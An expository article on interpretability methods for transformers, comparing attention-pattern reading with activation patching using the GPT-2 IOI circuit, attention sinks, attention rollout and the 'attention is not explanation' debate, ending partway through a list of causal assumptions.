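# Activation patching and attention patterns: what each assumes, how each misleads, and how to check one against the other

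## What the two methods measure

Mechanistic interpretability studies which internal parts of a neural network help produce its output, what each part contributes, and how they combine. Much of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind almost all large language models, and researchers often use two methods. One is reading attention patterns, tables that show how much each attention head (one of the transformer's basic parts) draws on each earlier position in the text. The other is activation patching, in which they run the model, overwrite one internal value with another, and measure how the output changes. Both methods provide evidence for the same sort of claim, for instance that a particular head copies a name from earlier in a sentence into the answer. But they provide different kinds of evidence, and understanding why requires knowing what a head computes.

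### Tokens, the residual stream and one attention head

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns the token at each position into a vector, called an embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something and adds the result to the vector at each position, so the running vector is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own but lets later layers read what earlier layers have written. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at each position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax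 function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

Attention layers alternate with multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) in the stack. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes attention layers as moving information between positions and MLPs as processing it within a position. An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, each adding its output to the residual stream. GPT-2 small, the 2019 model behind many of the results in this field, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all.

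A head works on three vectors that it computes from the residual stream. Write $x_i$ for the stream at position $i$. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is then

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \quad j \le i,$$

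and the head adds to the residual stream at position $i$

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O v_j .$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128, and $W_O$ is the head's output matrix. These formulas leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each layer uses it. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the weighting rule in the original transformer paper, *Attention Is All You Need*. They divided by $\sqrt{d}$ because the dot product of two random vectors has a variance that grows with $d$, and they suspected that very large scores would leave the softmax with gradients too small to learn from. To stop a position from attending to later ones, they set the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which makes those weights zero.

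The attention pattern is the table of all the $A_{ij}$. Each row sums to 1, so one weight in a row can rise only if others fall. For example, suppose the final "to" in "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" has scores of 3 for "Mary", 0 for each "John", and far lower for everything else. The softmax gives "Mary" a weight of 0.91 and each "John" 0.045. If the score of the second "John" also rose to 3, the weight on "Mary" would fall to 0.49, even though nothing at "Mary" had changed.

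The two formulas share no matrices. Queries and keys determine where the head reads, while values and the output matrix determine what it writes after reading there. Elhage and colleagues call these the QK circuit and the OV circuit. They illustrate the separation by imagining a model run twice, the second time with its attention patterns frozen from the first run. In a one-layer model without MLPs, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, because choosing where to read was the only non-linear step. Two heads can have the same pattern and opposite effects, because reversing the sign of $W_O$ leaves a head's attention weights unchanged but reverses its contribution to the output.

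In a deeper model, the vectors that a head reads already contain the output of earlier heads. An earlier head can therefore affect a later one in two ways. It can alter the later head's queries or keys, which changes the attention pattern, or it can alter the values, which changes what the later head moves but not the pattern. A pattern also doesn't show what in the query and key produced a high score. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) still describes the field as lacking tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token.

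### The IOI task

The sentence about John and Mary comes from a task called indirect object identification (IOI). The model has to continue "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the circuit GPT-2 small uses to do this, and later work often returns to it. A circuit is a subset of the model's components that carries out some behaviour. The paper uses sentences built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time.

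A model can solve the task by finding the names in the sentence, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that together do roughly this and sorted them into seven types. The table lists the heads by layer and head number, both counted from zero, and describes what they do on the example sentence.

| Head type | Heads | Where it reads | Job |
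|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", from the first | Signals that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | At "and", from the first "John" | Records at "and" that "John" came just before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", from "and" | Gives the same signal as the duplicate token heads, by way of the previous token heads |
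| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", from the second "John" | Changes the name movers' queries so that they attend less to "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", from "Mary" | Copies "Mary" to the output |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | At the final "to", from one or more of the names | Mostly copies names, and matters chiefly when an experimenter disables the name movers |
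| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At the final "to", from "Mary" | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |

Where a head attends and what it writes need separate evidence, as the name movers illustrate. They give the indirect object an average attention weight of 0.59, but that doesn't establish what they do with it. Wang and colleagues therefore took the residual stream at a name, passed it through a head's value and output matrices as if the head attended to nothing else, and checked whether the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. It was more than 95% of the time for each of the three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers attend in the same way, so an attention pattern alone would not distinguish the two types. When the same test is run with the sign of the negative name movers' output reversed, the name is in the top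 five 98% of the time.

With every head outside the circuit disabled, the model kept 87% of its usual preference for the right name. The account is still incomplete, because Wang and colleagues left the MLPs intact throughout and say they do not understand what makes the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

### Activation patching as three runs

Researchers can learn what a component contributes by changing its output and seeing what happens. Meng, Bau and colleagues used an early and influential version of this method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to study where a language model recalls facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in. They ran the model normally, ran it again with random noise added to the subject's embedding, and then repeated the noisy run with one internal state restored to its normal value. In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability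 of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 statements. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the loss.

Many later experiments corrupt the prompt by changing a word instead of adding noise. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out the procedure in a form that fits the IOI task directly:

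1. **Clean run.** Run the model on "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and store its activations. The right answer is "Mary".
2. **Corrupted run.** Run it on the same sentence with the second "John" changed to "Mary", and record the output. The right answer is now "John".
3. **Patched run.** Run the corrupted sentence again, but overwrite one activation, say the output of head 9.9, with its stored value from the clean run. Everything downstream of that point recomputes as usual.

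Repeating the third run for each of the 144 heads shows which ones can move the answer back towards "Mary". Putting a clean activation into the corrupted run is called denoising, and putting a corrupted activation into the clean run is called noising. The replacement can also be a constant, such as zero or an average.

The usual measure of the effect is the logit difference, the score of the right answer minus the score of a chosen wrong one. For the example it is

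$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{John}),$$

with "Mary" first in all three runs, including the ones where "John" would be correct. GPT-2 small's average on clean IOI sentences is 3.56. Since the softmax exponentiates, a sentence with that difference makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. To compare patches, Zhang and Nanda put the result on a scale set by the two unpatched runs:

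$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. In an invented example, the clean run gives "Mary" a logit of 15 and "John" 12, so LD is 3. The corrupted run swaps the two logits, so LD is −3. The patch changes them to 13 for "Mary" and 14.5 for "John", so LD is −1.5. The normalised effect is (−1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.25, so patching this one activation recovered a quarter of the gap. The score is negative when the patch lowers LD below its value in the corrupted run.

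By the same arithmetic, a patch that wrecked the output and left both names with equal logits would have an LD of 0 and a normalised score of 0.5, without having restored anything. For reasons like this, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise looking at the logits of the individual answers as well. They still trust the logit difference more than the alternatives, because the residual stream is a sum and, apart from the final rescaling, the logit difference is a linear function of that sum. A head that writes +1 in favour of "Mary" therefore adds 1 whatever the other heads have written, whereas its effect on the probability of "Mary" would depend on how high that probability already was.

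What a patch can detect depends on the pair of prompts. John-and-Mary sentences that differ only in who gives the book are both in English, and both call for a name next. A component that deals only with those shared facts has the same activation in both runs, so patching it changes nothing, however important it is. The choice of prompts can also separate two kinds of information that one component carries. Wang and colleagues suspected that the S-inhibition heads pass on both the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first occurred. They took the heads' outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions and patched them into runs on ordinary IOI sentences, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. With outputs from sentences that swapped the positions of the two names in the first clause, it fell to −0.99, so the wrong name now had the higher logit.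 Position evidently matters more than identity, which a sweep over heads with a single pair of prompts would not have shown.

A patching result also applies only to the network it was measured in. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) replaced the outputs of heads at the last token with outputs from another IOI sentence. They looked for the smallest set of heads that would make the model prefer that other sentence's answer more than 90% of the time. The set had three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of five models of the same architecture, trained alike except for the random seed, although all six models solved the task at least 98.9% of the time. Among ten training runs of Pythia-160m, another small model, the number ranged from one to five. The seven head types in the table are therefore findings about one set of weights, and a researcher who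 moves to another model has to repeat the search.

### An observation and an experiment

An attention pattern is an observation of where a head read from on one input during an unmodified run. Activation patching is an experiment that changes the value of one part of the computation and measures how the output changes. A large attention weight does not imply that the output would change if the head were removed, and a large patching effect does not show where the head was reading or whether its attention pattern affected the result.

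*MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for running such analyses, replicates the IOI work and reports both measurements for the same heads. In the three name movers, attention from the last token to the indirect object was 0.81 for head 9.9, 0.74 for 9.6 and 0.46 for 10.0. Replacing the output of one head at a time with its value from a corrupted prompt reduced the logit difference more for these three than for any other heads in the model, so here the two methods agree. But replacing all three outputs at once with their averages raised the logit difference slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520. Wang and colleagues had similarly found that disabling all three reduced it by only 5%.

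These three heads do attend to "Mary", but the model also contains backup name movers, so its output does not depend on the three heads in the way their attention patterns suggest. Someone who took the attention weights as a measure of importance would have wrongly expected performance on the task to collapse.

Patching can also miss what attention patterns show. When Wang and colleagues patched the S-inhibition heads' influence on the name movers' queries, the logit difference fell sharply. This showed that the connection mattered, but not what it did. They then looked again at the attention patterns, this time in the patched run, and saw that the name movers had shifted weight from "Mary" to the first "John".

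## Reading an attention pattern and what it leaves out

One ordinary run of a model yields the attention pattern of every head, so researchers often look at the patterns first. Many seem easy to interpret. In BERT, Google's 2018 language model, some heads link verbs to their objects ("baked" to "cake") and others link pronouns to the people they stand for ("her" to "lawyer"), as Kadem and Zheng (2026) recount in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, summarise earlier work which found that early layers attended mainly by position, middle layers matched syntax most closely, and deeper layers attended over longer distances.

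A model with 144 heads produces 144 attention patterns for every sentence, so someone who looks through them can find one that fits almost any explanation. A careful reader uses the explanation to make a numerical prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

### From a picture to a score

Suppose the story is that a head finds the indirect object in IOI sentences. The procedure is then:

1. State the role as a cell in the attention table. Here it is the row of the final "to" and the column of "Mary".
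2. Run the model on a few hundred prompts with the same structure but different names, objects and wording. Locate both positions afresh in each prompt, because a name that takes up two tokens shifts everything after it.
3. Record the weight in that cell for every prompt, and keep the spread as well as the average.
4. Compute the same score for every other head in the model.
5. Repeat on prompts that separate the supposed role from its rivals. In the example sentence, "Mary" is also the fourth word. If the two names in the first clause swap places, a head that tracks the indirect object will follow "Mary" to her new position, while a head that always reads the fourth word will now read "John".

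The score also needs a baseline. A head that spread its attention evenly would give each position in row $i$ a weight of $1/i$, which is 0.07 at the end of the fourteen-token sentence about John and Mary. The name movers' average of 0.59 is about eight times that. At the third token of a text, the same evenly spread head would give each position 0.33, so an average over early and late rows is hard to interpret.

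In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), comparing average attention weights undercut a plausible explanation of why a language model sometimes uses a word that the prompt tells it not to use. The explanation was that the model attends to the forbidden word and neglects the "Do not". On the group of prompts where most failures occurred, the average weight on the forbidden word was 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes, and the weight on "Do not" was 0.006 in both. Because the forbidden word received more attention than the negation in successes as well as failures, looking only at the failures would have seemed to confirm the explanation.

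Those figures, however, are averages over heads. In a model with 144 heads, a single head whose weight on "Do not" rose from 0 to 0.6 would raise the average by only 0.004. One head can therefore behave quite differently in the two cases even when the average shows no difference, which is a reason to score heads one at a time.

### Weight is not contribution

A high score establishes where a head reads but not how much it brings back. Each position $j$ adds one term to the head's output at position $i$:

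$$c_{ij} = A_{ij}\, W_O v_j, \qquad \lVert c_{ij} \rVert = A_{ij}\, \lVert W_O v_j \rVert .$$

The attention pattern shows only the weights $A_{ij}$, not the vectors $W_O v_j$ that they multiply. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a comma whose vector has a norm (length) of 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 to a name whose vector has a norm of 5. The comma's contribution to the head's output has a norm of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the name's has a norm of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. A heatmap of this head would highlight the comma, although the name's contribution is more than five times as large.

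*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) argued for analysing transformers with vector norms. This takes little extra work, because the run that yields the weights also yields the value vectors, and the researcher plots $\lVert c_{ij} \rVert$ instead of $A_{ij}$. It is best to take the norm after the output matrix, because $W_O$ can stretch some value vectors and shrink others. It is also best not to rescale the rows to sum to 1, because the total size of a row shows whether the head is writing much, which the attention pattern cannot show.

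Norms have a blind spot of their own, which is direction. Two contributions of length 0.5 that point in opposite directions cancel completely, yet each looks substantial in the plot. A long vector can also be irrelevant to the answer. For a late head that writes more or less straight to the output, a sharper measure is the part of $c_{ij}$ that bears on the logit difference,

$$(u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}) \cdot c_{ij},$$

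where $u_{\text{Mary}}$ and $u_{\text{John}}$ are the rows of the final matrix that produce the two logits. Apart from the final rescaling, this is what the head's reading of position $j$ adds directly to the score. It is positive for a name mover reading "Mary" and negative for a negative name mover reading the same word, a distinction that neither the weight nor the norm can make. It does miss anything the head contributes by way of later layers. For an S-inhibition head, whose job is to change the queries of other heads, that is most of the effect.

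### Attention sinks

Weight and contribution often differ most at attention sinks, positions that receive heavy attention from many other positions almost regardless of the text. In language models the usual sink is the first token, often a marker that opens every text and has no meaning of its own. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the first token frequently gets the largest weight in 98% of the heads of LLaMA and other widely used models. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports strong sinks in about 80% of the heads of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

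To measure how common sinks are in a model, Barbero and colleagues use a score called the sink rate:

$$\text{sink rate} = \frac{1}{LH} \sum_{\text{heads}} \mathbf{1}\left( \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} A_{i1} > \epsilon \right).$$

The model has $L$ layers of $H$ heads, the text has $T$ tokens, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ counts a head if its average weight on the first token exceeds $\epsilon$, usually 0.3. The inner average is the useful part for reading a particular head. The survey also describes a rule that finds sinks anywhere in the text by adding up the attention each token receives from all positions and flagging tokens that get more than $\tau$ times the average. Because every row sums to 1, the average total is 1 and no token can receive more than $T$, so the survey's example threshold of 1,000 cannot flag anything in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer.

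The most widely discussed explanation is that the softmax makes each row of attention weights sum to 1, so a head must attend somewhere even when it has nothing to add at some position. If it puts its weight on a position whose value vector is close to zero, it writes almost nothing to the residual stream. Researchers call this a "no-op", the programming term for an instruction that does nothing.

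Barbero and colleagues illustrate this with a head in the first layer of Google's language model Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the marker at the start of the text. Of the tokens they plotted, the start marker has the smallest value norm and the apostrophe has the largest, so the head makes a large change after an apostrophe and very little change elsewhere. On a text with few apostrophes, the head's attention pattern would be an almost unbroken stripe down the first column. Someone who judged the head by its attention weights alone would conclude that it looks up something at the beginning of the text, and would miss the few rows where it makes a large change.

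Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, show how small the sink's value has to be for this to work. Suppose the head gives the sink a weight of at least $1 - \epsilon$, no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$, and the head's output is no longer than $\delta$. All the other positions together can cancel at most $\epsilon V_{\max}$ of what the sink contributes, so the sink's value vector $v_s$ must satisfy

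$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1 - \epsilon}.$$

If a head puts 95% of its attention weight on the sink and the largest value norm is 5, its output norm can be at most 0.1 only if the sink's value norm is at most 0.37. A sink with a much larger value norm is therefore not a no-op, even if its attention pattern looks similar.

Such sinks exist. Fesser and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on an artificial task in which it had to pick out one token and add a transformed copy of that token's vector to every position. The model learned to have all positions attend to the chosen token, which produced the familiar stripe, but the sink's value vectors were as long as those of ordinary tokens, with norms around 5.5. They call this a broadcast sink. They also looked for both types of sink in large pretrained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence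 of patches. In one of these, DINOv2-G, sinks in early and middle layers had value norms below a fifth of the ordinary size, while a second group in deeper layers had values of ordinary size and added nearly the same vector to every position.

Interventions supported the distinction. Setting the value of a no-op sink to zero barely changed the model's final representations, whereas doing the same to a broadcast sink changed them substantially. Removing the attention to a no-op sink was also disruptive, probably because the softmax then shifts its weight to positions whose values are not small. Replacing a broadcast sink's value with the value from a different image had a much smaller effect than inserting an ordinary value. The word "broadcast" is therefore a little misleading, since these heads seem to send out largely the same thing for every image, more like a fixed adjustment than a message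 about the input. The experiments used vision models, in which every position can attend to every other, so how common broadcast sinks are in language models remains to be measured.

Deleting the first column of the pattern and rescaling the rest is a common shortcut, but it can mislead with either kind of sink. If the sink broadcasts, the deletion discards a real part of the head's output. If it is a no-op, the rescaling exaggerates the remaining weights. A head that gives 0.95 to the start marker, 0.04 to a noun and 0.01 to everything else would now appear to give the noun 0.8. Su and colleagues define sinks as uninformative tokens, which would make deletion seem safe, but the reader still has to find out whether a given sink is uninformative. Plotting the norms of the contributions avoids having to decide whether to delete the column. A no-op sink shrinks in the plot, a broadcast sink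 stays visible, and the other entries keep their actual size.

### Mixing over layers

Researchers label the columns of an attention pattern with words, but a head reads the residual stream, which after the first layer also holds what earlier heads have written. For example, the induction heads of the IOI circuit attend to "and" only because of what a previous-token head has written at that position. A reader who relied on the column label alone would wrongly conclude that these heads look for conjunctions.

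The same problem appears when researchers compare attention with measures of importance. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) reports how well attention weights agree with the effect of leaving out either an input token or one of the intermediate vectors that the attention layer reads. In every model it covers, the weights agreed better with the effect of leaving out intermediate vectors. This is because the layer applies its weights to those vectors, and only the heatmap matches the weights to input tokens.

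Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) tested the effect of depth more directly in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*. They trained small transformers to predict simulated time series in which they knew exactly which past values influenced each new one. They then tried to recover those influences from the trained models, once from the attention scores and once with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method related to gradients that traces an output back through the whole network to the inputs. With a one-layer transformer, attention recovered the structure fairly well and agreed with relevance propagation. In the deep transformers, which had four layers, attention revealed little of the structure.

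The deep models had still learned the structure, although their attention scores no longer showed it. On the harder data, with non-linear or long-range influences, relevance propagation recovered the structure more accurately from the deeper models than from the shallow ones. Wang, Wang and Huang attribute the change in attention scores to mixing by repeated attention, residual connections and MLPs, but their experiment varied only the depth and did not separate these causes. Their models were also tiny and worked on numbers. Still, GPT-2 small has three times as many layers as their deep transformer, and there is no obvious reason why mixing would be less of a problem with language.

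One response is to follow the mixing through the layers. Mondal and Jagtap (2026), in *In Transformer We Trust?*, describe two methods for this that Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020. The simpler one, attention rollout, treats each weight as the proportion of one position's content that goes into another, and multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers:

$$R = A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(1)}.$$

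Rollout needs a single attention matrix for each layer, so users typically average the heads when a layer has several. In an example with three positions and two layers, position 3 in layer 2 gives 0.8 of its attention to position 2 and 0.2 to itself. In layer 1, position 2 gives 0.7 to position 1 and 0.3 to itself, while position 3 gives 0.5 to position 1 and 0.5 to itself. The rollout weights for position 3's output are then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66 for position 1, 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for position 2, and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for position 3. The layer-2 pattern alone gives position 1 no weight, although rollout attributes about two thirds of the content to it.

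The other method, attention flow, treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from each input to the output. In Abnar and Zuidema's comparisons, both methods tracked the model's predictions better than raw attention did.

Rollout is a reasonable way to find candidate routes through a model, but it measures poorly how much information travels along them. It is still built from attention weights alone, so it inherits the problems described above. If every layer gives 0.9 of its attention to the start marker, the product of the attention matrices will assign nearly all the weight to that marker, whatever its value vectors contain. Averaging over heads also blends a head that copies a name with another that suppresses it. Mondal and Jagtap add that in vision transformers rollout neglects the residual connections and the non-linear steps, which leaves its maps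 noisy and unable to distinguish between the objects in an image. Users often average each matrix with the identity matrix to allow for the residual connection, but this fixes the residual connection's share of each position's content at one half, whatever the sizes of the vectors.

Sinks seem to limit how much information mixes between positions. Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread to the vectors at other positions. It spread much further when they left out the start-of-text marker, and the attention patterns became much smoother. Prompts should therefore include the marker if the model's training texts did, because otherwise the patterns may be unlike those of the model in normal use.

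### The dispute over attention as explanation

Even after a researcher has scored an attention pattern, weighted it by norms and traced it through the layers, a different pattern might have led to the same output. In 2019 this possibility set off a dispute about whether attention explains a model's predictions at all. The dispute is often cited in discussions of transformers, but Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that it mostly concerned a much simpler kind of text classifier. In that classifier, a BiLSTM, which is a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions, produces a vector $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer averages those vectors with weights $\alpha_t$, and a classifier turns the average into a prediction.

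In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention explained the predictions of such a model, the attention weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both expectations on tasks that included sentiment analysis, medical diagnosis from hospital notes, and question answering.

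For the first test, they ranked the words of each text by attention and by gradient (how much the output responds to a small change in the word), and compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.37 on IMDb film reviews. On newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball, it was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. No dataset had an average above 0.47. When they replaced the BiLSTM with a layer that processes each word separately, the averages for both reviews and posts rose to about 0.65. This fits the mixing explanation, since a BiLSTM's vector for one word can contain information about all the others.

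*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) objects that Kendall's $\tau$ is misleading here because it gives weight to the order of the many words that hardly matter, which is mostly noise. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged this problem, but replied that noise should equally have lowered the agreement between gradients and the effect of deleting a word. Those two measures agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention.

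Jain and Wallace's second test drew more of the criticism. They kept the trained model's word vectors fixed and replaced only the attention weights. First they shuffled the weights at random, 100 times per text, and often saw little change in the output. Then they searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by at most 0.01. In one negative film review, the model had put most of its attention on "waste", but they found weights concentrated on "was" that gave the same 0.01 probability that the review was positive. They argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction.

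A little algebra shows why such alternatives are easy to find. For a yes-or-no classifier with weights $\theta$, the prediction depends only on

$$\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t = \sum_t \alpha_t\, (\theta \cdot h_t),$$

which is a single number. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, so the attention layer has 178 weights that it can set freely and the prediction constrains only one combination of them. If the BiLSTM has also spread the information in "waste" to the vectors of nearby words, then $\theta \cdot h_t$ will be similar for many words, and it will hardly matter which of them get the weight. There was an exception in the diabetes dataset. When a patient's notes indicated diabetes, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because the evidence lay in a handful of telling words.

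The same year, Serrano and Smith modified attention weights and found, according to Bastings and Filippova's summary, that the weights often fail to identify the representations that matter most to the prediction. This is a problem with the model's own attention pattern, whereas Jain and Wallace showed that other patterns would have done as well.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to the design of the substitution test. A trained model computes its attention weights from its word vectors, using parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace bypassed that computation and searched for new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any model would produce those weights. They concede that the attention layer might be very unlikely to produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought the standard too strict, because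 a second possible explanation does not make the first one false.

They proposed their own tests, again on LSTM classifiers. In one, they fixed all the attention weights at the same value and retrained the model. If the model does just as well, attention contributed little to its performance, and the dataset can't be used to settle the question. They dropped the two news datasets because the retrained models did nearly as well on them. In another test, they gave the attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation, to find out whether the weights contain information that a different model can use. The table gives the results as F1 scores, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1.

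| Dataset | LSTM, learned attention | LSTM, uniform attention | Simple network, uniform weights | Simple network, LSTM's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST (film sentiment) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

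The adversary in the last column is a complete model that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to match the original's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. It had to use one set of parameters for every text, which removed the freedom they had objected to. They found such models, including one on IMDb that reached an F1 of 0.906 with attention weights at an average distance of 0.405 from the original's, on a scale from 0 to 0.69. But on three of the four datasets, the adversary's weights were much less useful to the simple network than the original's. The exception was Anemia, where the adversary had stayed closer to the original pattern.

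Attention weights also normally vary somewhat between training runs. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight copies of the model from different random starting points, and in the diabetes data, the copies' attention patterns already differed considerably for patients without the diagnosis. An alternative pattern is only surprising if it differs from the original more than two ordinary training runs differ from each other.

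The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace's substitution shows that a particular trained model, on a particular text, did not need its own attention pattern to produce its output. It cannot show that the model might have produced the substituted pattern itself. The trained adversary shows that two models can make the same predictions with different patterns, so a model's predictions don't determine its pattern. It doesn't show which words the original model relied on. The test with the simple network shows that learned attention weights contain information about which words matter for the task, though the LSTM itself may make little use of those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to a person, from faithful ones, which describe what the model did. They defend attention as a source of plausible explanations,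 and agree that their adversaries should make anyone who wants a faithful explanation cautious.

It is unclear how far the result extends beyond classifiers. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports an attempt to train adversaries for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the method did not produce different attention patterns on those tasks. A language model's output is even harder to match, because it has tens of thousands of logits where a yes-or-no classifier has one number. But a transformer adds together the outputs of many heads, so other heads can compensate for a change in one head's pattern. Measuring only the logit difference also reduces the output to a single number, which is easier to match.

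In work on circuits, the observation that head 9.9 reads from "Mary" stays true even if many other attention patterns would have led to the same answer. The dispute casts doubt on the further claim that the model answers "Mary" because the head reads from there, and studies of recent language models have found cases where such a claim fails. Kadem and Zheng therefore treat attention patterns as a source of hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by changing something inside the model.

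## Setting up a patching experiment

To test a claim about a head by patching, a researcher must choose which two prompts to compare, how much of the model to replace at once, which run to patch into, and what to measure. Each choice involves a causal assumption and can change which heads seem to matter.

### Components as mediators

Activation patching is based on causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, or mediator. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease, so the drug works partly through the aspirin and partly without it. Pearl isolates the effect through the aspirin by imagining that each patient doesn't get the drug but gets as much aspirin as they would have taken while on it.

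Write $x$ for treatment and $x^*$ for no treatment, $Z_x$ for the aspirin a patient takes under treatment, and $Y$ for the patient's health. The natural indirect effect is

$$\mathrm{NIE} = E[Y_{x^*,\,Z_x}] - E[Y_{x^*}].$$

The natural direct effect comes from the opposite experiment, which gives the drug but holds the aspirin at its untreated level.

In a clinical trial, nobody can observe how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken under treatment, so estimating these effects requires further assumptions. Researchers don't have this problem with a language model, because they can run it on both inputs and copy an activation from one run to the other. The corrupted prompt corresponds to no treatment, the clean prompt to treatment, and the activation to the aspirin. The first term of the formula is the metric in the patched run and the second is the metric in the corrupted run,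 so denoising a component measures its natural indirect effect.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used this framework to study gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1, and this change is the total effect. To measure the indirect effect through a single neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it has for "man". They also treated attention heads as mediators, using sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. Replacing the attention weights of 10 heads in GPT-2 small had as much effect as replacing those of all 144.

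### Four assumptions

Moving from "this patch changed the output" to "this component carries the information" takes four assumptions:

1. **The two prompts differ only in the information of interest.** If they also differ in length, grammar or topic, the patch carries those differences too.
2. **The component is a sensible unit.** One head can carry several kinds of information, and several heads can share one kind. In their survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) list whole layers, heads, single neurons and directions that combine many neurons as possible mediators. A researcher who patches only one of these may miss what another would reveal.
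3. **The patched state is one the model could be in.** Otherwise the output may reflect how the model handles a strange state, which is a different question from how it does the task.
4. **The metric tracks the behaviour.** A change in the number has to mean a change in the ability under study.

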